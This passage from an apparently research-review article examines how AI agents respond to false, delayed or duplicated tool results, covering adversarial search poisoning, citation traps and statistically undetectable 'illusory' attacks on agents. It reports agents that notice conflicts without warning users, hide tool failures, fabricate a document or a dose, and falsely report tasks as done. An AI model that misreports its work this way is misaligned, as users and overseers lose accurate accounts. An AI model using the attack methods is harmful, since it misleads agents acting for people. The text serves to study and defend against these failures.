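Here o is the number the code printed and o′ is the number the agent reads. The size of the error depends on p, and d determines whether the number becomes larger or smaller. The value of s is either +1, which keeps the number's sign, or −1, which reverses it.

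Suppose an agent runs code to multiply 48.2 by 7.5, and the code prints 361.5. If p is 20, r is 1.2. With d = +1 and s = +1, the agent reads 361.5 × 1.2 = 433.8. With d = −1 it reads 361.5 ÷ 1.2 = 301.25, and if s is −1 as well, it reads −301.25. The program applies the same factor to every number the code prints, so running the code again produces the same false result. An agent could expose the fault by printing the number 1, which it would read as 1.2 in the first case.

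For plausible errors, p ranged from 1 to 100, and about half of these errors changed the size of the number by 10% or less. For large errors, p ranged from 101 to 10,000, so the number grew or shrank by a factor of at least two, and sometimes about a hundred. Agents still adopted 24.5% of the returns with large errors, compared with 35.5% of those with plausible errors.

Whether an error reversed the number's sign mattered more than how large the error was. Among plausible errors, agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers with the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. Someone who has not worked out 48.2 × 7.5 can easily believe it is 433.8, but can rule out −433.8 because two positive numbers cannot have a negative product.

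Adoption also varied with the kind of calculation. Agents adopted 13.0% of false sums, 42.7% of false products and 57.1% of false logarithms. How suspicious a number looks therefore seems to depend on how precisely the agent can predict the result. One can express this as the difference between the returned and expected values divided by σ, the uncertainty of the prediction. If an agent expects about 360, give or take 100, then 433.8 is only 0.7σ away and looks normal. If it has done the multiplication and expects 361.5 to within 0.5, the same result is about 145σ away. Agents adopted false logarithms just as often on the problems they could solve without a tool, so many of them may not have predicted the result precisely when they had one.

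An agent can still have good reason to trust the tool over its own calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent calculates correctly 90% of the time and a Python interpreter 99.9% of the time. If they disagree, either the agent is wrong and the interpreter right (0.10 × 0.999 ≈ 0.1), or the agent is right and the interpreter wrong (0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009). The interpreter is therefore about 111 times more likely to be right. This reasoning can justify reporting 433.8, but not a negative product of two positive numbers, because a sound interpreter running correct code would never print one.

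In the search task, agents adopted 12.6% of answers that belonged to a different question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. They adopted 36.9% of invented answers, such as a chancellor called Teslan Fengrave or a year written as 54543. An invented name is no closer to the truth than "11", but it is the right kind of answer. With text, then, the comparator's "difference" depends partly on whether the answer is the right kind. The summary task did not test the size of the difference in a comparable way, because its second condition kept the true claims and added a false one.

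### Whether it matters that the result comes from a tool

The researchers also gave six models the same false content in three ways: as a tool return, as something the user had found out, and as text under the heading "Context".

| False content about | Adopted from a tool | Adopted from the user | Adopted as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from a web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Documents | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
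| Calculations | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source made a large difference only for calculations. This difference can't be attributed entirely to the authority of tools, because the instructions for the code executor also told the model to use it to solve the problem. When the user supplied the number, the model had no tool and could do the calculation itself.

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested how readily Claude Opus 5 accepts false tool results. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item with a meaningless name, or abstain if it had too little basis for choosing. In the key trials, the only code it saw for the item was false. The model adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier message in the model's own turn. When the experiment was repeated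 four days later, the figures were 7 of 24 for tool results and none of 24 for earlier messages.

Bronder then ran a fairer comparison and found that a false claim can persuade the model without coming from a tool, although the earlier results suggest that tool results have special authority. The user announced two records in advance, one from a tool and one in ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the ordinary text. Both rates are so close to the maximum that the experiment could not have detected a small advantage for ordinary text or shown that the two are equal.

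In Bronder's task, the model also had no way to discover that the code was false, so following the record was arguably the right way to complete the task. This may explain why ordinary text was so effective there and so ineffective for calculations, since a model can check a multiplication but can't work out an arbitrary colour code. Together, the experiments suggest that whether a model accepts a false result depends on whether it has another way to get the answer, and whether its instructions direct it to use that way or the tool.

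### Noticing an error without correcting it

Agents often behaved as if they had noticed something was wrong. In the arithmetic task, nearly every model called the tool more often when it returned false results. These extra calls do not prove that the models were treating the tool as unreliable, because a model that predicted a different number might rerun its code to check for a bug of its own.

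The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Among cases in which a model adopted a plausible false number, the smaller of two Qwen models had mentioned a conflict in 88% (312 of 355) and stated the correct value in 73%, but it did not warn the user in any of these cases. The larger model had mentioned a conflict in 96% of its cases and stated the correct value in 64%. The statements of the correct value are stronger evidence than the mentions of a conflict, which included remarks about rounding and formatting and may sometimes have been trivial.

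Agents that adopted false content in the search and arithmetic tasks rarely warned the user. Of the answers with such content that the researchers could examine, 4.2% included a warning. Muse-Glimmer-30B gave most of these warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. The instructions called for a short final answer on the last line but did not forbid a warning before it.

These models only partly resemble the typists who took credit for corrected words. The typists' fingers slowed after errors they did not report, whereas the models had often stated the conflict before they gave the false answer. The models may have treated the instruction to use the tool as an instruction to report whatever it returned, but the experiment did not test this.

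The models' internal activity also differs detectably between true and false returns. The researchers recorded this activity in three models just after the first tool return and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true returns from false ones, using only cases in which the model went on to accept the number. Given a random pair of one true and one false return from problems it had not seen in training, the probe gave the false one the higher score between 99.3% and 100% of the time. This shows that the information is present, but not that the models use it. The probe may also have picked up superficial signs of the alteration, such as an impossible minus sign.

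AI agents sometimes fail to notice false tool results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into tasks that agents based on six models carried out with simulated services. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when it was an explicit error and in 58.8% when it was a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of cases in which nothing was wrong. Compared with that baseline, explicit errors raised the rate by about 65 percentage points and plausible wrong values raised it by 32.

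Kaynar and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents worked with real files and databases. Agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data, but in only 15.3% of runs where the system refused permission to read a file. In one run with partial data, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of the rows it had received, when the full total was $48,750. Agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, which suggests that most of them never suspected the data.

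Extra reasoning does not reliably stop agents from accepting false tool results. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, false answers became 8.3 percentage points more common. In the arithmetic task, the Qwen models with reasoning also adopted fewer plausible false numbers than those without. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models changed their plan more often after a fault, but were no better at recovering from it.

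### What reduces adoption, and what it costs

A method that makes agents distrust every tool would lower the adoption rate, but it would also make the tools useless. A remedy therefore has to be judged by two numbers: how often the agent adopts false returns, and how often it answers correctly when the returns are true. The researchers tested three instructions on six models:

- Compare: check the return against what you already know.
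- Verify: if the return conflicts with what you know, make a different check.
- Disclose: tell the user about any unresolved conflict.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: correct with true returns | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adopted false returns | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: correct with true returns | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
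| Sub-agent: adopted false returns | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor: correct with true returns | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor: adopted false returns | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

"Verify" had the best balance, because it reduced adoption with every tool while barely lowering accuracy. Its effect on search was small, but searching again in this test only returned the same false answer, so the result is little evidence of how well checking against an accurate source would work. "Compare" reduced adoption more in the search and summary tasks but made agents reject more true information. In search, nearly all of that increase came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with true returns fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Accuracy hardly changed for the other five models, so developers would need to test the instruction on their own model.

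In other experiments too, prompt wording alone did not reliably protect agents from false tool results. In Kraishan's experiment, asking agents to check each result did not improve detection. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested models that looked for security flaws in code and sometimes received false assurances from a code-analysis tool. Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Adding a separate step that checked the assurances and showed the model which ones it had refuted recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, without reducing accuracy when the evidence was true. A second model gained 6 points, which could have been chance.

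Forced checking can also make agents reject good results, although the one direct measurement is small. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), a test of mathematical agents, two models each rejected 3.2% of correct outputs (one in 31) when reflection was mandatory and none when checking was optional.

Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model to supervise the agent. Correct recoveries from a fault rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version of the supervisor judged only whether an answer looked made up, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The final version uses ordinary code to check whether the figures in an answer appear in the tools' output. This catches invented figures, but an answer that copies a false tool result will still pass.

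Labels on the search results had a modest effect. When the instructions told agents to consider a result's reliability, the label "low" reduced average adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.3%, and with the label "high" it was 74.9%. Without that instruction, labels made no clear difference. The researchers labelled only false results, so nobody knows how many true results agents would have rejected because of a "low" label. In Bronder's first experiment, the model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials when the tool result included the words "unchecked" and "retrieval is not verification". Results with this wording also made the model less likely to choose the code when it was correct.

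Training did little better. The most successful method trained the model on pairs of responses to the same false return, teaching it to prefer the one that resisted it. This lowered adoption in all three models tested, by at most about 5 percentage points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful searches raised adoption by 12 points and lowered accuracy with true returns by 11. The training sets were small, with only 327 pairs for the best method, so these results don't rule out that training could work on a larger scale.

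The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. They used the average difference between its activity after false returns and after true ones, hoping this would make the model more sceptical. Weak steering helped Qwen3-30B, whose adoption fell from 58% to 45% while its accuracy with true returns stayed at 100%. The strongest steering cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with true returns fell to 10%, and many answers were unusable. In Gemma-4-31B, accuracy with false returns improved when the researchers subtracted the pattern instead. Adding the pattern therefore doesn't reliably make a model more sceptical, even though a probe can tell the two kinds of return apart almost perfectly.

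Giving the model another source of information helped most clearly. When Claude Opus 5 could call a separate checking tool in Bronder's task, it did so in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code. The tool was always correct, calling it had no downside, and the prompt invited the model to use it. Agents in real use will rarely have such a tool, although reading back an action's effect through an independent channel follows the same idea.

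### When someone controls the tools

False tool results can be deliberate. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can change what tools return but cannot see or alter the agent's instructions or the model itself. Such an attacker might plant pages that a search engine will find or add false entries to a database.

The study's first attack put false passages among ten search results. With one false passage, the agent confidently reached the wrong verdict on a claim in 40.2% of cases, compared with 7.9% without an attack. With five, the rate rose to 57.9%. False sources outnumbered genuine ones in the search test with the 418 questions, but these results show that they can mislead an agent without being in the majority. The second attack added invented papers to a citation network, with references that led in a circle.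 An agent that follows these references wastes its limited number of tool calls, whether or not it believes the papers' claims.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to one attack does not predict resistance to the other. Statistical models trained to predict the success of one attack did little better than chance when tested on the other. The main experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a smaller follow-up repeated them with five newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of wrong verdicts (26.3%) but still entered 58.0% of the citation traps.

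Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of wrong verdicts among the newer models and also entered the fewest traps, so the two weaknesses may be partly related. But a model can do well on one test and poorly on another. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of plausible false calculations but 67.7% of plausible false search answers. None of these experiments tested agents built on models released since September 2026, so the newest agents may have different rates and weak points.

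### False facts and false reports of an action

Most of the false tool results in these experiments misstate facts about the world, such as who is chancellor of Germany, rather than what the agent did. The high acceptance rates show that agents rely on tool results, which are also how they learn about their own actions. However, these rates do not measure how often an agent will wrongly believe that it has sent an email or saved a file.

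The code executor comes closest to giving the agent false feedback about its own action. The agent writes the code, the computer runs it correctly, and the tool returns a false version of the output. However, the calculation changes nothing outside the program, and the researchers scored only the final number, not what the agent believed its code had done.

Kraishan's simulated services included file systems, share trading and travel booking, where some calls change something. When the fault was a plausible wrong value, the call had its normal effect and only the report was false. For example, an agent that had bought 100 shares might read that it had bought 140 and then sell 40 too many. But the 58.8% detection rate also includes calls that only look something up, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents detect a false report of their own action.

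## Late, missing and disconnected feedback

A false report about an agent's own action can do more damage than other false information, because the agent may repeat the action, skip it or build on it. Suppose an AI agent orders a transfer of £1,250 from a company's account to its landlord. The process can fail at several points between the order and the reply, and each failure leaves the agent with a different false belief. "Belief" here means whatever the agent treats as true in its later answers and actions.

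| Fault | What the agent reads | What happened | Likely false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call never runs | "Transfer completed" | No money moved | The landlord has the rent |
| The reply gets lost | A time-out | The bank paid the rent | The transfer failed |
| The reply arrives late, attached to a later payment for electricity | "Transfer completed" for the electricity | The bank paid the rent but not the electricity | The electricity is paid and the rent is not |
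| The bank is a test copy | "Transfer completed" and a lower balance | Only the copy changed | Real money has moved |

### A success message for a call that never ran

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) documents silent failures, which look like successes, in 15 real services. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool fail in eight ways. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value without support or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the tool's reply had the status "error", no answers were dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was missing or unusable, the share of dishonest answers ranged from 3.5% when the reply broke off early to 45.3% when the value was blacked out.

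Those tools only looked things up, whereas *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that changed designs in engineering software. Agents that worked in a single shot, without a loop of further tool calls, said they were done on 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64.1% of these claims were correct. The researchers classed 22 of the attempts as silent failures, compared with 5 when agents had to use tools in a loop and 4 when a separate checker reviewed the work.

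In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on a computer, reportedly lost a user's files after mistaking a failure for a success. According to the user's published account, he had asked it to move the files into a new folder. The first failure was in executing the command to create the folder, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file instead, so each file apparently took the same name and overwrote the one before. Listing the directory before moving anything would have revealed that the folder was missing.

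### A lost reply

Now suppose the bank executes every order, but each acknowledgement has a 5% chance of getting lost, and the agent repeats the order until it receives one. The first order always moves money. The agent sends a second in 5% of cases and a third in 0.25%, so the average number of transfers per intended transfer is

1 + 0.05 + 0.05² + … = 1/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.05

Over 10,000 rent payments, that comes to about 526 extra transfers, and about 500 landlords receive the rent at least twice.

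If orders can get lost as well, the average stays at 1.05, because an order that never reaches the bank costs another attempt but moves no money. What changes is the meaning of a time-out. If 5% of orders and 5% of acknowledgements get lost,

P(transfer made | time-out) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

Assuming that every time-out is a failure, or that every one is a success, would be wrong about half the time, so the agent has to check whether the transfer went through.

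Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents respond when a call times out. Nine recent models billed customers, sent emails, published posts and started software deployments in six simulated services. The simulator could make a call time out before or after executing it, with the same error message in both cases, and it recorded which calls it had actually executed. When the timeout came after execution, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked whether it had gone through before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

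Some of this care came from an instruction that every action happen exactly once. When Li removed it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that an immediate check could have resolved, mostly because of the weaker models. Automatic retries did more damage. When Li added retries that the model could not see, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

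A unique request identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key, makes it safe to repeat an order. The agent attaches a key to the transfer, and the bank stores it with the result. If another order arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. If the agent repeats the order until a reply arrives, the transfer happens exactly once, so the average falls from 1.05 transfers to 1.

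The label has to stay the same across retries and differ between payments. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time, rounded to an interval. A retry that falls into the next interval therefore gets a new label, and the agent can pay the landlord twice. Two intended payments of the same amount to the same person within one interval get the same label, so the bank would ignore the second. An agent can avoid both problems by choosing a label once for each intended payment and storing it.

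### An order that is still on its way

Checking before a retry prevents a duplicate only if the first action's effect is already visible. Suppose the rent order times out, but the bank has queued it and will execute it after 90 seconds. The agent checks the account after 20 seconds, finds no transfer and orders another, so both go through. In Li's experiment, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of such runs, although they almost never did so when only the reply was lost.

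Li proves that checking cannot solve this without a limit on how long an order may stay in the queue. An order that times out may be lost for good, or the bank may execute it after a delay δ. The agent sees the same time-out and the same empty account in both cases until the delayed transfer becomes visible. If the agent always gets the rent paid within some time T when the order is lost, it must send a second order by then. When δ is long enough to keep the first transfer invisible until after T, the agent will also send a second order in the delayed case, and the landlord will be paid twice.

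Waiting helps if the agent knows how long to wait. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking led to exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour led to exactly one execution in only 84% of runs, and a run took 50 minutes on average. Without a set waiting rule, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the order produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose listings lagged behind, and they had counted the documented lag from the time-out instead of from the unknown moment when the order would execute.

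Agents duplicated writes they could not check at all in 13% of runs, compared with about 30% for ordinary writes they could check, because they usually asked a human operator about those they could not check. The simulated operator answered after 15 minutes and was always right, which most companies can't offer.

Li also made the network deliver some orders twice. The agent then receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check anything, so only an identifier attached in advance can help. In the original simulation, only customer charges and one social network accepted identifiers. Li then let every service accept them, with these results for four models:

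| What happened to the order | Duplicates, few services accept identifiers | Duplicates, all services accept them |
|---|---|---|
| Executed, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Executed, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Executed 90 seconds late | 61% | 9% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached identifiers in 98% of the runs with faults, without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first order without an identifier or changed the identifier for the retry.

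### A reply matched to the wrong call

Suppose the rent transfer times out, the agent goes on to pay the electricity bill, and it then receives the delayed "completed" for the rent as the reply to the electricity payment. If the electricity payment failed, the agent will wrongly believe that it has paid the electricity bill but not the rent. It may then pay the rent again and leave the electricity bill unpaid. Tool-calling software normally prevents this by labelling each reply with the number of its call, but the numbering can fail.

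*FailureAtlas* (2026) records a related fault in LiteLLM, a program that passes messages between applications and language models. LiteLLM reset the number that distinguishes simultaneous tool calls, so their contents merged into one malformed call. This fault is better documented than Gemini CLI's loss of files because it has a public bug report and code that reproduces it. The error occurred before execution, since the command LiteLLM passed on was no longer the one the model had written.

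Late messages can mislead an agent even when their labels are correct. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks in which a main agent keeps working while sub-agents send it results. In one, the agent has just saved an agreed price of $42 when an older offer arrives. In another, a completion message arrives a second time and the agent should do nothing. Nine agents averaged 40.2 out of 100 for handling out-of-date or out-of-order messages and 8.6 for repeated ones. These low scores somewhat overstate the confusion, because an agent also got zero if it ended its run before the message arrived. All nine agents also completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one (26.0% on average) than when they arrived together (29.7%).

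A message can go out of date after the agent reads it. Zeng and colleagues describe a case in which one sub-agent reports that a program passed its tests, and another sub-agent then changes the program. The report was true when it arrived, and no later message corrects it. How long information stays usable depends on what it describes. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) contrasts stock prices, which may need refreshing within seconds, with the list of United Nations members, which can go unchecked for a year. An account balance is more like a stock price, particularly if other people can spend from the account.

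Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncTool*, came closest to varying delay in steps. Their agents worked on two or three tasks at once, and the result of each tool call arrived after a set number of conversation turns. GPT-4.1 completed 34.6% of the sets of tasks when the delay was zero or one turn, 29.5% when it was one or two, and 26.4% when it was always two. Eleven of the twelve models tested at these three settings did worse with each increase. Weaker models often didn't wait for a result they needed and sometimes made up values for it.

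Irregular delays may be worse than long ones, because they can change the order in which results arrive. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) compared agents that learned by trial and error to balance a simulated pendulum. The agents, which were not language models, performed worse when they used observations in the order they arrived than in the order the events occurred, and the gap widened as the delays became more random.

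None of these experiments is equivalent to the ones that delayed a BCI user's cursor by between a quarter of a second and almost four seconds. Shi and colleagues compared only a few settings, counted the delay in conversation turns and measured completed tasks. Apparently nobody has yet lengthened the delay in fine steps and asked an AI agent after each action whether the outcome was its own doing.

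### A bank that is only a copy

Developers often test agents on a copy of a real system. If an agent orders a rent transfer there, the call runs, the reply arrives on time and the balance falls by £1,250. Every message accurately describes the copy. The agent is wrong only if it concludes that the landlord has the money, and checking the balance won't reveal the mistake, because that balance is also part of the copy.

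All the agents in Li's experiment were in this position. Their instructions told them that their tools "act on live production systems", but the customers, charges and emails existed only in the simulator. Nobody measured whether the agents believed the instructions. An agent could also make the opposite mistake, taking a real bank for a copy and making a transfer it would otherwise have refused.

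### Misled or misreporting

An agent that wrongly tells its user "the rent is paid" may have been misled, or it may have had good evidence that the payment failed and did not report it. The user cannot tell which from the message alone. Better feedback helps an agent that was misled but does little for one that ignores or conceals the feedback it gets.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had evidence that they had failed. They gave 11 models 200 ordinary tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed, for example because the tool for reading a file returned an error. When the reading tool was broken, the agents answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of tasks on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When they had to download a document that did not exist, they failed to report this in 61% of cases,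 and in 45% they wrote and saved a false document. GPT-5 did neither, because although it often wrote a substitute file, it said that the contents were synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

They define upward deception by an inequality:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report, and τ is the true record of the agent's actions, its observations and the state of the world. The function Φ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds when the report describes a success and the record contains a failure. The inequality does not include the agent's beliefs, so an agent that honestly passed on a bank's false "completed" message would count as a deceiver.

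This problem is smaller in the experiment, because most of the agents had received signs of failure. One agent's log contained the line "Dose found: None", but the agent still gave its user a specific dose. An agent can have a message in its transcript without taking it into account. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may treat an error as a minor glitch and continue as if the tool had worked.

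Changes to the instructions help separate these explanations. When Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess and to report anything unusual, the rate of unreported failures fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Removing the required answer format lowered the rate by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Neither change gave the agents new information about the failure, so many of the original false reports probably did not come from a lack of evidence.

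In two of the studies of silent failures, changing the prompt reduced false answers. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, an added sentence told the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The model could evidently recognise most of the failures, but an instruction to declare a status may also make a model read the reply more carefully, and so prevent a false belief as well as a false report. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, agents often gave a wrong number even after a warning that the result was suspect. When the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer, the rate of wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%.

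Agents in Li's experiment duplicated an action in 1,279 runs. They reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. Many of these agents had been misled. They had received one normal success message when the network delivered an order twice, and had often checked and found nothing when an order was delayed. In pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out order had gone through, the agents took the same first action about as often (87%) as in repeated runs of the same situation (82%), so they had no hidden clue about whether it had gone through. It is harder to excuse an agent that received an error, resent the same email without checking and reported no uncertainty.

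### What would show that an agent held a false belief

The agent's final report is poor evidence of its belief, because the report itself is in doubt. Silence is also ambiguous. Kraishan, for example, judged whether agents had noticed a fault from what they wrote next, so an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. Measuring the belief separately from the report would give better evidence.

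Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this for a simpler task. The open model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid, drawn in text, to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated what it believed about its position, the key and the door in two ways, by training probes on its internal activity and by asking it directly in a separate run. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value an action gives up compared with the best action for the same beliefs:

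R = max over a′ of E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

In this formula, a is the action the model took, a′ is any action it could have taken, V is the value of the result, and E averages over the states the model may believe it is in. If R is near zero, the action fits the estimated belief. In three cases, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked but still walked into the wall, so the mistake did not come from a false belief about the wall.

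The same calculation applies to the rent. Suppose, with invented values, that a correct "paid" is worth 1 to the agent, a false "paid" is worth −10, and "not confirmed" is worth 0. If the agent's estimated belief that the transfer went through is 95%, saying "paid" has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. This is better than 0, so R is zero and the report fits the belief. If the estimate is 20%, saying "paid" has an expected value of 0.20 × 1 − 0.80 × 10 = −7.8, so R is 7.8 and the agent's belief does not support its report.

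A small R does not prove that a report was sincere. An agent trained to look successful may value the answer "paid" whether or not it is true, and a false report would then fit its preferences. The estimate of the agent's belief therefore matters more than the gap, but that estimate is uncertain. In the grid, after the model had reasoned, a probe identified its exact position in only 13% of cases when tested on states outside the probe's training data. A probe can also find information that the model does not use. For example, probes distinguished true from false calculator results even when the models accepted the false ones. Okcu and colleagues never gave their model false feedback, so their experiment provides a method but does not measure the rate of false beliefs.

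A direct test could give an agent the same rent transfer many times and randomly vary only whether the reply is a true success message, a false one or an error. In one copy of each conversation, researchers would ask the agent whether the money had moved, when it had nothing to gain by appearing successful. In another copy, they would give it a task that depends on the answer, such as deciding whether to pay a late fee. If the agent treated the rent as paid in both copies after the false message, and as unpaid or uncertain after the error, that would be strong evidence that the message had produced a false belief. If it told its user that the rent was paid but set money aside for the late fee, it would have misreported.

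## Testing whether an action caused the outcome

An agent that doubts its feedback can try to predict it more precisely, so that smaller errors stand out. For example, an agent that has calculated 48.2 × 7.5 itself will see that 433.8 is wrong. But more precise predictions do not help if the false feedback has exactly the same statistics as the true feedback. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Illusory Attacks* how an attacker can produce such feedback.

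### False feedback with the right statistics

Their simplest example is a system that starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time. An agent reads the state and picks an action, and its reward depends on whether the action suits the state, but an attacker can change the reading. If the attacker always shows the wrong state, the agent sees A in two-thirds of rounds instead of one-third, and can notice this after enough rounds. A more careful attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A in 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of rounds, as it would without an attack, although the reading is wrong in two-thirds of rounds.

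Franzmeyer and colleagues measure how detectable an attack is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(h) log [P(h)/Q(h)]

Here h is a possible history of the agent's actions and observations, P(h) is its probability without an attack, and Q(h) is its probability under attack. An attack is called ε-illusory if it does as much damage as it can while keeping D at or below a chosen limit ε, and perfect if D is zero. For the attacker who always shows the wrong state, D is (1/3) log 2, or about 0.23 per round, so 13 rounds typically shift the odds towards the truth by a factor of about 20. For the careful attacker, D is zero, so no statistical test can do better than guessing.

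The researchers then attacked trained agents in four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. For a perfect attack, they showed the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, which was just as likely as the original. They then ran a second simulation from that false start, fed the agent's actions into it, and showed the agent the results. The agent saw a pole that responded correctly to every push, while the real pole fell. Its average score dropped from 500 to 30. An automatic detector flagged 3.1% of the attacked runs and 3.2% of the normal ones, but it flagged every run under a conventional attack at the larger of two sizes. Staying undetectable can limit the damage, however. The perfect attack lowered the score in a task with a one-legged hopping robot only from 958 to 679.

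Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short videos of two of the tasks to ten graduate students, who judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. The students found 34% of the normal videos suspicious and 32% of those with an ε-illusory attack, compared with more than 80% of those with conventional attacks. Ten people are too few to show that the rates for normal and ε-illusory videos are equal. The students only watched, so the study can't show whether someone balancing the pole would have felt in control of it.

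The perfect attack requires an attacker who knows how the system behaves, sees the agent's actions and controls everything the agent observes. The agent also gets no independent information about its reward while acting.

Later work has changed some of these assumptions. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who has to learn the system by watching it. Their detector works like the comparator, except that it averages the prediction error over many repetitions of the same action in the same state. It compares the value the agent expected from the action with the reward and next state it observed. Given enough observations, it reliably detects the attack without false alarms if and only if

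Φ > 2(1 + γ)q

where Φ is the smallest shift in expected value that the attacker's errors about the system cause, q is an upper bound on the error in the agent's own value estimates, and γ is the weight on future rewards. Better prediction therefore does help against an attacker with an imperfect model, because it makes q smaller. But the time the agent needs to learn the system grows in proportion to the time the attacker has spent learning it.

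An attacker can also corrupt the prediction itself. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the attacker randomly picks a false version of the environment before the agent starts training, so the agent learns the best behaviour for that version instead of the real one. The paper derives a minimum loss that the agent can't avoid. A forward model does not by itself protect an agent from cruder attacks either. In *CIVA* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues slightly altered the images shown to DreamerV3, an agent that uses a learned model of its world, and reduced its reward on a simulated walking task by 26%.

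### Withholding the action

Most sources of false feedback are much less capable than the attacker in these experiments. The computer that moved the virtual third hand had no access to the participants' brain activity, so a participant could have discovered that the feedback was false by sometimes not picturing the movement. The hand closed on 80% of cues regardless of what the participant pictured. If a participant had not pictured the movement on three cues, the chance of the hand staying still on all three would have been 0.2³, or 0.8%.

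It would be a mistake to conclude from a single movement on a withheld cue that the cap is disconnected, because a real BCI also misfires. Take the working BCI from the earlier example, which closes the hand on 10% of cues without the imagery. The possible results of withholding the imagery three times then have these probabilities:

| Times the hand closes on three withheld cues | Disconnected cap | Working BCI |
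|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.1% |

A single movement is about 2.5 times as likely with the working BCI as with the disconnected cap, so it is weak evidence that the BCI works. Two or three movements are strong evidence that the BCI is not working.

A participant will rarely know the misfire rate in advance, so the proper test is to compare how often the hand closes with and without the imagery. The difference between the two rates is an estimate of the contingency. With 20 cues of each kind, it should be about 0.70 for this working BCI and close to zero for the disconnected cap, where chance will seldom push it beyond 0.25. Detecting a weak connection reliably takes many more cues, roughly 300 of each kind if the imagery raises the rate only from 70% to 80%.

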